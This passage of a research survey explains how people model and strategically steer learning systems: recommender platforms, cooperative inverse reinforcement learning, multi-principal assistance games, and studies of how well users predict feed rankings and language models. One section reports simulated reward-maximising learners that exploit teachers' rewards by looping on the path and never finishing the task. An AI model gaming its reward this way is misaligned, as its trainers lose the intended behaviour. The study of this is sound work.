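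Economists like second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, because bidders have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan report from a companion paper that when learning programs do the bidding, users do have a reason to misreport that value to their programs. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid less than their true value, users prefer to tell their programs the truth. So a designer can't assume that a system that gives people no reason to lie will still give them none when they act through learning software.

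Kolumbus and Nisan write that a user who wants to influence such play must have a "theory of mind" of all the programs, including her own. The programs themselves have no theory of mind, and each one acts only to keep its own regret low, not to reward or punish another.

### Users and recommendation services

Cen and colleagues use a repeated game to study how strategic users affect a platform. The horror fan who ignores comedies to keep them out of her feed is an example from their work. The platform assumes a short list of possible user types and starts with a belief about which type she is. It updates that belief by Bayes' rule each time she clicks or doesn't click.

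At first her strategic clicking helps the platform. The platform earns one point per click, so in the earlier example its score rises with hers, from 0.5 to 0.79. Cen and colleagues prove that when the user and the platform have the same payoffs, a strategic user never leaves the platform worse off than a naive one would. They describe her behaviour as a form of coordination.

The harm comes when the platform wants to change its algorithm. Suppose it plans to remove films it classes as toxic, including most of the horror films she likes and all the comedies she dislikes. After the change, her best plan would be to click only on comedies. She would enjoy nearly every film in her feed, and the platform's score would rise to almost 1. But in the platform's records, she never clicks on comedies. Cen and colleagues prove that in cases like this the platform can predict a loss from a change that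 would bring a gain. They also show that the prediction can be badly wrong even when the new algorithm is extremely similar to the old one and the platform can represent almost any pattern of behaviour.

Modeling users in more detail can hurt the platform too. The horror fan gets the feed she wants because "clicks only on horror" is the closest match on the platform's list of user types. If engineers add a type that fits her clicks better but comes with a feed she likes less, her trick stops working, and whatever she does next may bring the platform fewer clicks.

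Cen and colleagues recommend that platforms remove the reason for strategic clicking, for instance by letting users choose an algorithm or give feedback directly. A "no more comedies" button would let the horror fan click on the comedies she enjoys without getting more comedy recommendations later.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a user's first days with a service as a signalling game, in which one player's choices reveal something the other cannot observe. The service first commits to a policy for turning early choices into later recommendations. It then shows new users some content, and they choose partly with those later recommendations in mind. The signal is noisy, so the service can misjudge even a user who chooses carefully.

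A listener who loves folk music may also enjoy the hits that everybody enjoys. If she plays a hit in her first week, the service may classify her as an average listener and recommend hits from then on. She can set herself apart by skipping it, but then she misses a song she would have liked. A talk abstract from Caltech's Linde Institute lists three proposed remedies. One is to tell users that the service won't base recommendations on content that everyone likes, which would let this listener play the hit. Another is to start with content that is personal enough to be informative but that the user will probably like anyway.

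Passing for a different type of person can take more sacrifice than skipping a song. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator who offers people individual incentives to choose a sustainable option and infers from their choices how much persuasion each of them needs. Someone can get better offers by choosing as a person who needs more persuasion would. She then has to keep this up even on days when she would rather choose differently, and the model subtracts this loss from what she gains through the better offers.

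### What the user has to know

Each of these plans requires some knowledge, and some require a good deal else.

| Plan | What the user must know | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fake past a fixed pass mark | The mark and the cost of faking | One attempt |
| Refuse until the price drops | What the program gains from each outcome | Patience |
| Lull a mean-based learner, then switch | The above, how it learns, and when the game ends | A long game and careful timing |
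| Lead a designer who retrains quickly | How well past attempts worked | Very many attempts, made jointly with others |
| Misreport to one's own agent | Everyone's payoffs and where the programs will settle | Rivals who don't do the same |
| Withhold clicks from a film service | The algorithm and its list of user types | A few missed films |

The shopper's plan requires the least understanding. She needs to realise that the shop wants her custom and that her refusals affect the price she is offered, which many people who haggle would guess. The drivers don't need to know the pricing formula either, because Zrnic and colleagues model users who learn by trial and error. But their theorem describes what happens in the limit, and their simulations ran for 50,000 rounds.

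The other plans assume that users have an accurate picture of the learner, which is the point in doubt. Cen and colleagues think the effects they describe will get worse when that picture is imperfect, but they leave that case to later work. This is plausible for the harm to the platform's data but less so for the benefit, since a user with a false belief about the algorithm can end up with a feed that suits neither her nor the platform.

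If even a computer can't efficiently find the best plan against a learner, people presumably won't find it either, but they may not need it to exploit the learner. Refusing to pay \$8 is a simple plan, and no other plan does better in that game.

Researchers who know this theory disagree about how people behave. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that users will mostly pick whatever they like best at the moment and rarely consider where the whole system will end up, with a possible exception when they suspect that a service is pushing content on them regardless of their interests. But Haupt and colleagues report from a large online survey that users choose content strategically to influence later recommendations, though the survey relies on self-reported behavior.

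A theorem gives the payoff a user would get by finding the best plan and carrying it out, but the shopper might never think of refusing. Or she might refuse for four weeks, conclude that the shop will never lower its price, and pay \$8 in the fifth, just before the price would have dropped. Researchers can't work out mathematically how common such failures are, but they can measure it in experiments, such as those in which people play a duopoly game against a learning program.

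## The case that modelling the learner helps it learn

The shopper who refuses to pay \$8 uses what she knows about the pricing program against the shop. The same sort of knowledge can help a system if the user wants it to succeed. Someone training a household robot wants it to learn her preferences, and she can show them more clearly if she knows what it will infer from each action. On this view, designers should want users to understand the learning procedure, because keeping it secret makes cooperative users worse teachers, even though it might stop some others from gaming the system.

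Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a mathematical form. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour, assumes that she is getting what she wants as efficiently as possible, and infers what she wants. They saw two flaws in using this method to build helpful robots. First, a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to bring her some. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising *her* reward. The second flaw is harder to fix. Someone making coffee efficiently doesn't stop to show where she keeps the spare supplies, or what to do if the pot has sat on the hotplate too long, so she doesn't teach the job very well.

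Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot. At the start, the human knows her own preferences, written $\theta$, and the robot has only a probability for each possible value of $\theta$. In every round, both players see the state of the world, choose an action, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on $\theta$. Both get more reward if the robot learns $\theta$, so the human has a reason to teach it, even though the rules don't mention teaching, and no reason to deceive it.

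### When an expert demonstration is the wrong one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. It does best by acting as if $\theta$ were the average of the values it still considers possible.

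Suppose her $\theta$ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. An expert, who does the task as well as possible and ignores the robot, would make two staples. But a robot that expects an expert can conclude from two staples only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25, so the robot acts as though she much preferred staples. If she makes one of each, it concludes that she values the two equally, which is almost right.

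| She makes | Value of her items | Robot's estimate of $\theta$ | Robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

She gains 4.1 on the robot's turn by giving up 0.02 on her own. Making one of each is the better choice when $92(1-\theta)$ and $92\theta$ are both below 51, which holds when $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. The expert would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

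Teaching gains only about 0.27 points on a total of about 69 in this game, averaged over all the values $\theta$ could take. Most people have clear enough preferences that the expert demonstration teaches the robot enough anyway. The example does prove that the best demonstration can differ from the best performance. It also shows how much the human has to know about the robot: what it can make, that it expects an expert, and that it will act on the average of the remaining values.

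In a larger test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid and then leaves it to navigate alone. The expert path went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching path visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, robots performed better after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert ones. They were easiest to teach when they expected the human to be good at the task but make some mistakes. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfection, it can't distinguish between the many preferences that would produce the same perfect path.

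Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve such games, which let them try bigger ones. In the solutions, the human again teaches, and the robot gets her more value by interpreting her actions as teaching. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the analysis to repeated play in which the human's preferences change over time. However, it requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins, and it proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn without that restriction.

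None of this involved real people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that designers should expect experienced users to teach in this way, but they admit that their solution assumes someone can program both players to follow an agreed plan, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". The game also assumes that the robot has exactly the same goal as the human. A music service that optimises plays and likes only approximates a listener's goal, even if her playlist learns from her alone.

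### How people teach with rewards

A teacher can reward and punish the learner as it tries things, instead of demonstrating a task. Engineers have adapted reinforcement learning to allow this by letting a person control the reward signal. This makes sense only if people give the kind of rewards the algorithm is designed to maximise. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* by studying how people reward and punish a simulated robot in real time.

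In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested one way it could fail. Suppose an owner wants her dog to walk along a path to the house and stay off the flowerbeds. She gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. A dog that takes each biscuit to mean "correct" will learn the route. A dog that wants as many biscuits as possible will walk back and forth along the path forever, because going back lets it earn the same biscuits again. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle.

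Ho and colleagues had people train virtual dogs to walk to a house on a grid of nine tiles. The route took four steps, up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were garden. Participants watched single steps by 24 different dogs and responded to each step on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. They were also asked which sequences of treats and punishments a dog would find worthwhile. Judged by those answers, 36 of the 39 participants had set up at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat.

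One such loop takes the dog three steps along the path, down through two garden tiles and back to the start. A teacher who rewards every correct step and punishes every wrong one will reward four of these six steps, including the one out of the garden. On a scale from −1 (the largest punishment) to 1 (the largest reward), participants' responses to the whole loop added up to 1.20 on average. An unexpected group of 16 people mostly rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction.

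Three further studies, each with 180 participants, tested whether people would notice the problem if they could watch the dog learn. The learners were working algorithms. Some maximised reward, while others treated each response as a clue about what the teacher wanted. Participants could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but were much better at teaching the second kind to finish the route. Reward-maximisers tended to collect their treats on the path and never go into the house. The better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the harder people found it to train.

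When Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden, every type of learner eventually learned the task. But the human teachers did not reduce their rewards for steps along the path any more when a learner was exploiting those rewards than when it was not. In one study, they gave larger rewards to the algorithms that were better at exploiting them.

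So a system can behave badly because its teachers misunderstand how it learns, even when no one means harm. The participants shared the designer's aim, and they were told in the instructions that their bonus depended on how well the dog did on its own.

In another of the studies, participants had a good idea of what the dog currently did but were wrong about how it learned. The dog improved on a preset schedule, whatever feedback it got. Participants' ratings of its ability closely tracked its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95. All 37 rated themselves above the midpoint of the scale as trainers, even though their training had no effect.

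This habit of treating rewards as messages presumably comes from dealing with other people, with whom it works. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to be as effective as a harmful one. Designers could therefore build learners that interpret rewards as people mean them. They could also help teachers follow the learner's progress. MIT Media Lab's *Socially Guided Machine Learning* describes learning as a collaboration in which the learner shows the teacher how much it has understood. Ho and colleagues did not test whether explaining the algorithm would have made their participants better teachers, which is the most important gap in the case for openness.

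### Should a robot assume that people are teaching?

If people act to teach a robot, the robot could take that into account when interpreting their actions. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examined whether it should. A literal human simply does the task well, and a literal robot assumes that she is doing so. A pedagogic human picks actions that will inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that this is why she picks them.

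In their example, a robot watches someone walk to her destination to learn whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

Now suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that grass is fine, and the human takes the pavement. A literal robot lowers this to about 33%. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a human who was teaching would have walked on the grass if it were fine. If the human was literal, the pedagogic robot has ruled out grass without enough evidence, and it may take the longer route forever. A literal robot paired with a pedagogic human merely stays less certain than it could be.

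We can score each pairing by the average squared gap between 1 and the probability that the robot gives to the truth, so that lower is better:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.250 | 0 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come out in this order in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff, though some may tie. Write $U$ for the shared payoff and give it two letters, the first for the robot and the second for the human, with $L$ for literal and $P$ for pedagogic. Then

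$$U_{PP} \ge U_{LP} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{PL}$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human. The second holds because the pedagogic human has adapted to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as it did before adapting. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human. So if a designer doesn't know which kind of human to expect, wrongly assuming a pedagogic human is a worse mistake than wrongly assuming a literal one.

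They then tried both robots on demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment by Ho and others. Participants crossed a grid on which some colours of tile lost them points. Half were only trying to score well, while the other half knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would get a bonus based on that person's points. Many of these teachers took detours across several safe colours, or looped over safe tiles, to show that those tiles were safe. So people do teach when they have a reason to, although these participants thought that the learner was human.

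Surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, though its lead there was too small to be statistically significant. This is partly because people differ: the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people trying to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. In simulations with this mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, but it still beat the literal robot. Real teachers must therefore also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

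Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's demonstrations better did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict actions better and still be worse for inferring preferences, because it may gain accuracy on actions whose meaning was already obvious and lose it on ambiguous ones. They suggest helping people understand the robot instead, since a simple robot that takes people literally may be easier to understand and therefore easier to teach. That supports telling users how a system learns, but it is also a reason for designers to be careful about building systems that rely on users acting on what they were told.

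### Several teachers and one learner

A robot that serves two people with different tastes can't share both their aims. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study robots that try to maximise the total reward of everyone they serve, while each person cares about her own. Knowing how the robot learns can then help a person get more than her share.

A thermostat could learn by averaging the temperatures that three housemates choose. Two of them choose 19 and 20 degrees, and the third wants 22. If she chooses 22, the house will settle at about 20.3. If she chooses 27 instead, the average is exactly 22. She exaggerates her demonstration, like the rater who pretends to love bullet points.

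A common family of algorithms for learning from demonstrations can be manipulated in much the same way, because it makes the robot's behaviour match the average features of the demonstrations it has seen. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the misleading demonstration that benefits a person most, if it knows what the other people demonstrated. So computational difficulty, which protects some learners, gives little protection here. In an earlier version of the work, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two people on a grid and found that whether one gained by misleading the robot depended on what the other liked.

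Better averaging won't solve this in general. A procedure is straightforward if everyone has an action that is best for them whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that, if people may have any preferences and the procedure involves no chance, it is straightforward only if it can produce just two outcomes or one person dictates the result. In 1978 he extended the theorem to procedures that use chance. These are straightforward only if they are lotteries over procedures that are each limited to two outcomes or leave the choice to one person, such as drawing a name from a hat and letting that housemate decide. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the theorem covers a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations, since each demonstration works like a vote.

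The theorem doesn't apply in every setting. If the thermostat used the middle temperature instead of the average, the third housemate would gain nothing by choosing 27, because the middle value would still be 20. This works if everyone likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. Auctions avoid the problem by making people pay. Fickinger and colleagues rule out both approaches for their robots, because preferences about real tasks are often too complicated for the first and their robots don't charge money.

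### Making people live with their demonstrations

Their own way out is to have people earn much of their reward through the work that the robot learns from. They call such an arrangement collegial. A person then chooses her demonstration $d$ to maximise

$$\beta\, R(d) + \mathbb{E}[R(\text{what the robot does})]$$

where $R$ is her own reward and $\beta$ is how much her own work counts compared with the robot's. If $\beta$ is zero, a misleading demonstration costs her nothing.

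Suppose three flatmates each cook a dish, and a kitchen robot then makes whichever dish the most flatmates cooked, choosing at random if there is a tie. One flatmate values curry at 0.5, pasta at 0.4 and soup at 0.1. Of the other two, one cooks pasta and the other soup. If she cooks curry, there is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she cooks pasta, the robot makes pasta, worth 0.4. So if she cares only about the robot's meal, she cooks pasta. If she also has to eat what she cooks, and cares about that meal as much as the robot's, curry is worth 0.83 to her in total and pasta 0.80, so she cooks curry.

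Fickinger and colleagues analyse the same voting rule and consider every way a person might divide one point of value among three options. In a third of these, she has some reason to vote tactically when $\beta$ is 0, but this falls to a ninth when $\beta$ is 1. They also prove that honesty is always best if $\beta$ is large enough. If each demonstration is a single action and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, $\beta > M$ is enough, because lying loses her at least $\beta$ and the robot can't give her more than $M$ in return.

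The required weight can be very large, though. If the flatmate valued curry at 0.46 and pasta at 0.44, her own dinner would have to count more than five times as much as the robot's for honesty to be her better choice, because someone who is nearly indifferent loses very little by lying. In one of Fickinger and colleagues' simulations, honesty became the better choice only when $\beta$ was above about 100. A useful robot will probably make $\beta$ smaller. Fickinger and colleagues noted in an earlier version of the paper that the weight on the demonstration shrinks as the robot acts more often. If the robot cooks every night for ten years, a single training dinner matters little by comparison.

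Consequences can also come from outside the task. Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from tweets in 2016 and that pranksters taught to make racist remarks in less than a day. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from work accounts, where people face consequences for offensive messages. That seems likely, but Tay would also have learned to write in the style of office email.

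Honest demonstrations are also limited, because they show only each person's favourite option. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option is best for the two together, with a total of 0.8 rather than 0.6, but neither person would ever demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot reward a person only for choosing something she hasn't chosen before, so that she works down her list and reveals her ranking. With $M$ options, they prove that the best possible total is at most on the order of $\sqrt{M \log M}$ times what this procedure achieves on average. The guarantee depends on people preferring rewards sooner rather than later.

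Putting enough weight on people's own actions to stop them lying can also stop them teaching. In the office-supplies game, the human gave up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. If her own items counted more than 205 times as much as the robot's, she would go back to making two staples and the robot to making 90.

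## How well people predict what a machine will do

The human who teaches the office-supplies robot and the shopper who refuses to pay \$8 both need to predict, at least roughly, how a machine will behave. Researchers have mostly tested the simplest kind of prediction, which is what the machine will do with a given input while its rule stays the same. People's accuracy on these tests ranges from almost perfect to barely better than chance.

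### Guessing how a feed ranks posts

In the feed-ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues, 1,250 people in the United States each studied a feed of political posts from Twitter/X sorted by one of 25 algorithms. Posts the algorithm ranked very high were at the top, and those it ranked very low were at the bottom. Nobody told the participants how the algorithm ranked posts. They had to spend at least a minute on the feed and could load more posts. They then answered ten practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without it. For each question, participants saw two new posts and had to predict which one the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would get about half of them right. They earned ten cents for each correct test answer beyond the fifteenth.

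Participants averaged 85% on five of the algorithms and 54% on the other twenty. Popowski and colleagues had predicted this split. Their theory is that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact and aligned.

An algorithm is available if its concept comes readily to mind. Someone looking at political posts will soon think of likes or nastiness, but probably not commas. Availability depends on the display as well as the person, so likes would come to mind less easily if the app hid them.

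A concept is compact if a person can hold it as a single idea. A formula with several ingredients can still be compact, because many people already think of likes, views and retweets together as "engagement". Expertise can also make a concept compact. A constitutional lawyer may think of "speech that American law allows" as one idea, while everybody else finds it complicated. Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views, is not compact, because nobody already thinks of that combination as one idea.

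A concept is aligned if the person and the algorithm apply it in the same way. (This is separate from the more common meaning of "alignment", which is whether an AI system shares human values.) One feed ranked posts by how caring they were, using a classifier that was only moderately accurate on political posts. A participant who correctly guessed "caring" would still often have disagreed with the classifier about how caring a post was.

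| The algorithm ranks posts by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | yes | yes | yes |
| Writing quality, as scored by the language model GPT-4o | yes | yes | yes |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | no | yes | yes |
| Likes minus 20 × retweets, divided by views | yes | no | yes |
| How caring a post is, as scored by a mediocre classifier | yes | yes | no |

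A machine's complexity is not a factor in the theory. People were good at predicting how GPT-4o, an enormous neural network, would rate writing quality, but they did little better than chance at predicting a program that counts commas. Their average accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five algorithms that met all three criteria, and at most 61.6% for each of the others. Algorithms that met one or two criteria were not detectably easier to predict than those that met none.

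Part of this is true almost by definition, because a person who has identified the right concept and applies it exactly as the algorithm does cannot get the answer wrong. The researchers also decided themselves which algorithms met which criteria. Still, the experiment could have found that two criteria were enough, or that people also needed the algorithm's inner workings to be simple, but it found neither.

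However, the 85% comes from easy questions. Every question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, and the order of neighbouring posts in a real feed would be much harder to predict. Popowski and colleagues also used few algorithms that platforms run, and they call some of their own "quite contrived". They expect many commercial feeds to be hard to predict because those feeds aren't compact. Users know that engagement matters but not how a particular platform calculates it.

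### Right answers from wrong theories

After the test, participants described how they thought their algorithm worked, and two researchers scored each description from 0 (no real match) to 3 (a complete match). Participants whose descriptions matched completely had answered 97.5% of the questions correctly. Those with a strong match averaged 90%, and those whose theory was entirely wrong averaged 55%.

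People who find the rule have little trouble applying it, but few find it. Only 133 of the 1,250 people gave a description that matched it strongly or completely, and 125 of those 133 had seen one of the five algorithms that met all the criteria.

Eight percent of participants got at least 80% of the questions right with a theory that had little or nothing to do with their algorithm. Someone guessing on all 30 questions would do that well about once in 1,400 attempts, so luck doesn't explain this. These participants had found a feature that correlated with the one their algorithm used. One woman, whose algorithm used the formula with likes, retweets and views, ranked the post with fewer words higher and scored 87%. Two people whose algorithm counted words like "I" and "we" got nearly everything right by marking down posts that were 15 to 17 days old. Always choosing the less toxic post would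 have matched the writing-quality algorithm 85% of the time.

A wrong theory like this predicts about as well as the right one, but it can be useless for gaming the system. In the posts that Popowski and colleagues used to test the likes algorithm, ranking by views gave the same answer as ranking by likes on every pair, so a person convinced that views decide the order would have scored 100%. If she then paid for extra views of her own post and it got no extra likes, its position would not change. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law applied to a user.

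Popowski and colleagues suggest a future experiment in which people rewrite a post so that it ranks higher. This would test whether people know what to change.

People's wrong theories involved things that a feed displays or that political posts bring to mind. Among people whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% believed that it used likes, replies or similar counts. People also wrongly suspected the time of posting (19%) and political leaning (17%).

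When the practice questions contradicted their theory, more than 50 participants said they had added another feature to it. One came to believe that the order depended on views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. People who held such theories almost never said how the features combined. This makes the theories hard to refute, since some combination would probably fit whatever they saw, and nearly useless for choosing between a popular old post and an unpopular new one.

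### What people believe about their own feeds

A decade earlier, researchers were still asking whether users knew an algorithm existed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues studied Facebook users in 2015 and found people who had no idea that Facebook filtered their feed. The title of their paper quotes one who "always assumed that I wasn't really that close" to a friend. Someone who explains her feed this way has no reason to click strategically, because she doesn't know there is an algorithm to influence.

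Eslami and others followed this in 2016 with a study of folk theories, including users' ideas about how to control their feeds. Engagement featured heavily in those theories, as it did in the later experiment. Folk theories can also cover what a narrowly defined mental model leaves out, such as the company's aims and whether they conflict with the user's.

Specific folk theories are generally more useful than vague ones. The belief that the algorithm shows people whatever the platform wants them to see can explain any feed after the fact. It may help someone decide to leave the platform, but Popowski and colleagues note that theories of this kind do not easily support strategic use of the platform. A theory about one part of the mechanism, for example that comments push a post up, is more useful because a user who is right about it can act on it without understanding anything else. But people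 rarely assemble these partial theories into a complete picture that they could test, so they can hold false ones for a long time and with too much confidence. They also pick up theories from other users, and sometimes work out an algorithm's behaviour together.

Watching the system more closely may not correct a false theory, because expectations can affect what people notice. Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues reported in 2018 that control settings can have placebo effects. A user who trusts a "show me less of this" button might feel that it works even if it does nothing.

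The older evidence is mixed on whether explaining the system to people helps. In *Tell me more?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues studied how the soundness of people's mental models affected their attempts to personalise an intelligent agent. This is close to steering, because personalising an agent means changing what it does later. Sanchez and colleagues cite the study, along with older work on devices and text editors, as evidence that understanding how a system works internally can improve performance, learning and satisfaction.

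*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could simulate a model's predictions. Popowski and colleagues cite it for the finding that revealing how a model works can make people *worse* at predicting it. They attribute this to the revealed workings being less compact than the idea people would otherwise have used. If that's right, a company could publish its entire ranking formula without helping most users predict its rankings.

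Such studies are hard to compare because researchers measure mental models in very different ways. Sanchez and colleagues list interviews, thinking aloud, free drawing and card sorting alongside prediction tests, and point out that each method rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is. Someone who draws a convincing diagram of how her feed works might still fail to predict what it will show.

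### Forecasting what a language model gets right

Chatbot users see how it handles some questions and have to judge from that how it will handle others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. They collected 19,000 examples of people drawing such conclusions, across 79 tasks from two standard sets of test questions for language models. People generalised consistently enough that software could predict their conclusions.

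The models' successes and failures did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them. This can happen because people who see a model answer several hard questions well start to trust it on related questions, including some that it gets wrong. They never come to trust a weaker model in this way, so they don't give it those questions.

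Dreyfuss and Raux argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people generalise badly from a machine's performance because they judge it by what is hard for humans. If an AI system fails at something any person could do, people take this as strong evidence that it is bad in general, and if it succeeds at something most people find difficult, they conclude that it must be very good. In laboratory experiments, this habit distorted participants' beliefs in predictable ways and could lead them to make poor decisions about whether to use the system. Dreyfuss and Raux also found signs of it in a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice.

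People can watch an AI agent perform repeatedly and still misjudge what it is good at. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had people estimate, over many rounds, how many of 12 trivia questions an AI agent would get right, and paid them more for closer estimates. Participants tended to overestimate the agent relative to themselves. They also expected an agent that was good at one subject to be good at the others, even after seeing evidence against this, and they never fully learned its particular strengths and weaknesses. In the feed experiment's terms, the theory that an agent is clever is available and compact but poorly aligned.

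These studies date from when GPT-4 was a leading model. Newer models answer more of these questions correctly, so a user who always expects a right answer will be right more often. That would raise her score on a prediction test without making her better at predicting which questions the model still gets wrong.

People may also misjudge how good their predictions are. Kandul et al. (2023) found that participants underestimated differences in how predictable AI was and sometimes overestimated their own skill at predicting it. Kandul et al. therefore doubt that people can control AI effectively in some contexts. A user trying to act strategically may likewise give up something she enjoys for a benefit that never arrives.

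People do not always predict a machine better by thinking of it as a machine. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models' own reports of what motivates them with people's expectations. Participants' predictions of what would motivate a model correlated with the models' reports at 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Expectations about what motivates humans correlated with those reports at 0.47. The two sets of expectations were unrelated, and together they accounted for 43% of the variation in the models' reports. So people who tried to think about a language model apparently set aside some of what they knew about humans, although it would have helped. These correlations measure how well people predict what a model writes about its motivation, not how hard it will work on a task.

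### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

The people in these studies were predicting the behavior of systems that somebody else had set up. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to each design a chatbot for emotional support by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins. Before chatting with it, participants rated the personality they expected it to have on eight scales, such as funny or serious, formal or casual, and honest or sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear).

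Karny and colleagues compared these ratings with measurements from inside the language model, a small one called Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To measure empathy, for example, they had the model answer questions under instructions to be compassionate and again under instructions to be detached. They averaged the numbers that the network computed internally in each case and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a vector $\mathbf{b}$, a direction in the network's internal space that corresponds to empathy. A participant's system prompt produces its own internal vector, $\mathbf{a}$, and its empathy score is

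$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

which measures how far the prompt pushes the network in that direction.

Participants had a fair sense of which prompts would produce more of a trait. Their predictions correlated positively with the scores on every trait Karny and colleagues could analyse, and the correlation for empathy was 0.68. Participants were much worse at predicting how strongly a trait would appear. The researchers counted the two ends of each scale as separate traits, left out "toxic" because no prompt scored as toxic, and found significant errors on 11 of the remaining 15. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. Their largest error was to greatly underestimate seriousness.

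There are reasons to trust the correlations more than the 11 errors. A score of 1 meant the highest score the researchers could get from prompts written to be as extreme as possible, and a participant who answers "8 out of 10" may have a different maximum in mind. Shorter prompts also produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a person could look too optimistic just because she wrote a lot. Someone who expects too much humour will usually also expect too little seriousness, so one mistake counts as two errors. Karny and colleagues also warn that their rating scale was coarse and may have made predictions look more extreme than they were.

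More fundamentally, the researchers compared the predictions with the scores, not with what the chatbots went on to say. In a check with artificial prompts that asked for different amounts of each trait, the scores followed the requested amount closely for empathy but only weakly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Where participants seemed to misjudge how factual their chatbot would be, the measurement could have been at fault.

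Before chatting, 42 of the participants saw a chart of their prompt's scores, which they rated 6 out of 7 for helpfulness on average. The chart seems to have increased their trust without much improving their understanding. They trusted their chatbots more than the other participants did, but they felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour, revised their prompts no more often, and ended up with similar chatbots.

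One participant who had the chart wrote that "changing the prompt completely changed the character more than I anticipated". A user who wants to steer a system needs to predict the effect of a change to the prompt. The experiment measured how well people predicted the result of a whole prompt, and someone could do that quite well without knowing what one added sentence would do.

### Learning where a translator fails

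Practice might improve people's predictions, at least if they lose something when they are wrong. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, with 45 people and a program that translates spoken French into English. Participants heard a short French passage, read the machine's translation, and saw a question about the passage that a second program would answer using the translation. For each sentence, they could accept the machine's version or pay for a professional one.

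A correct answer was worth 12 points, minus an equal share for each sentence she replaced. In a four-sentence passage, replacing one left her with 9 points and replacing all four left her with none. If she missed a mistranslation that caused a wrong answer, she lost 6 points.

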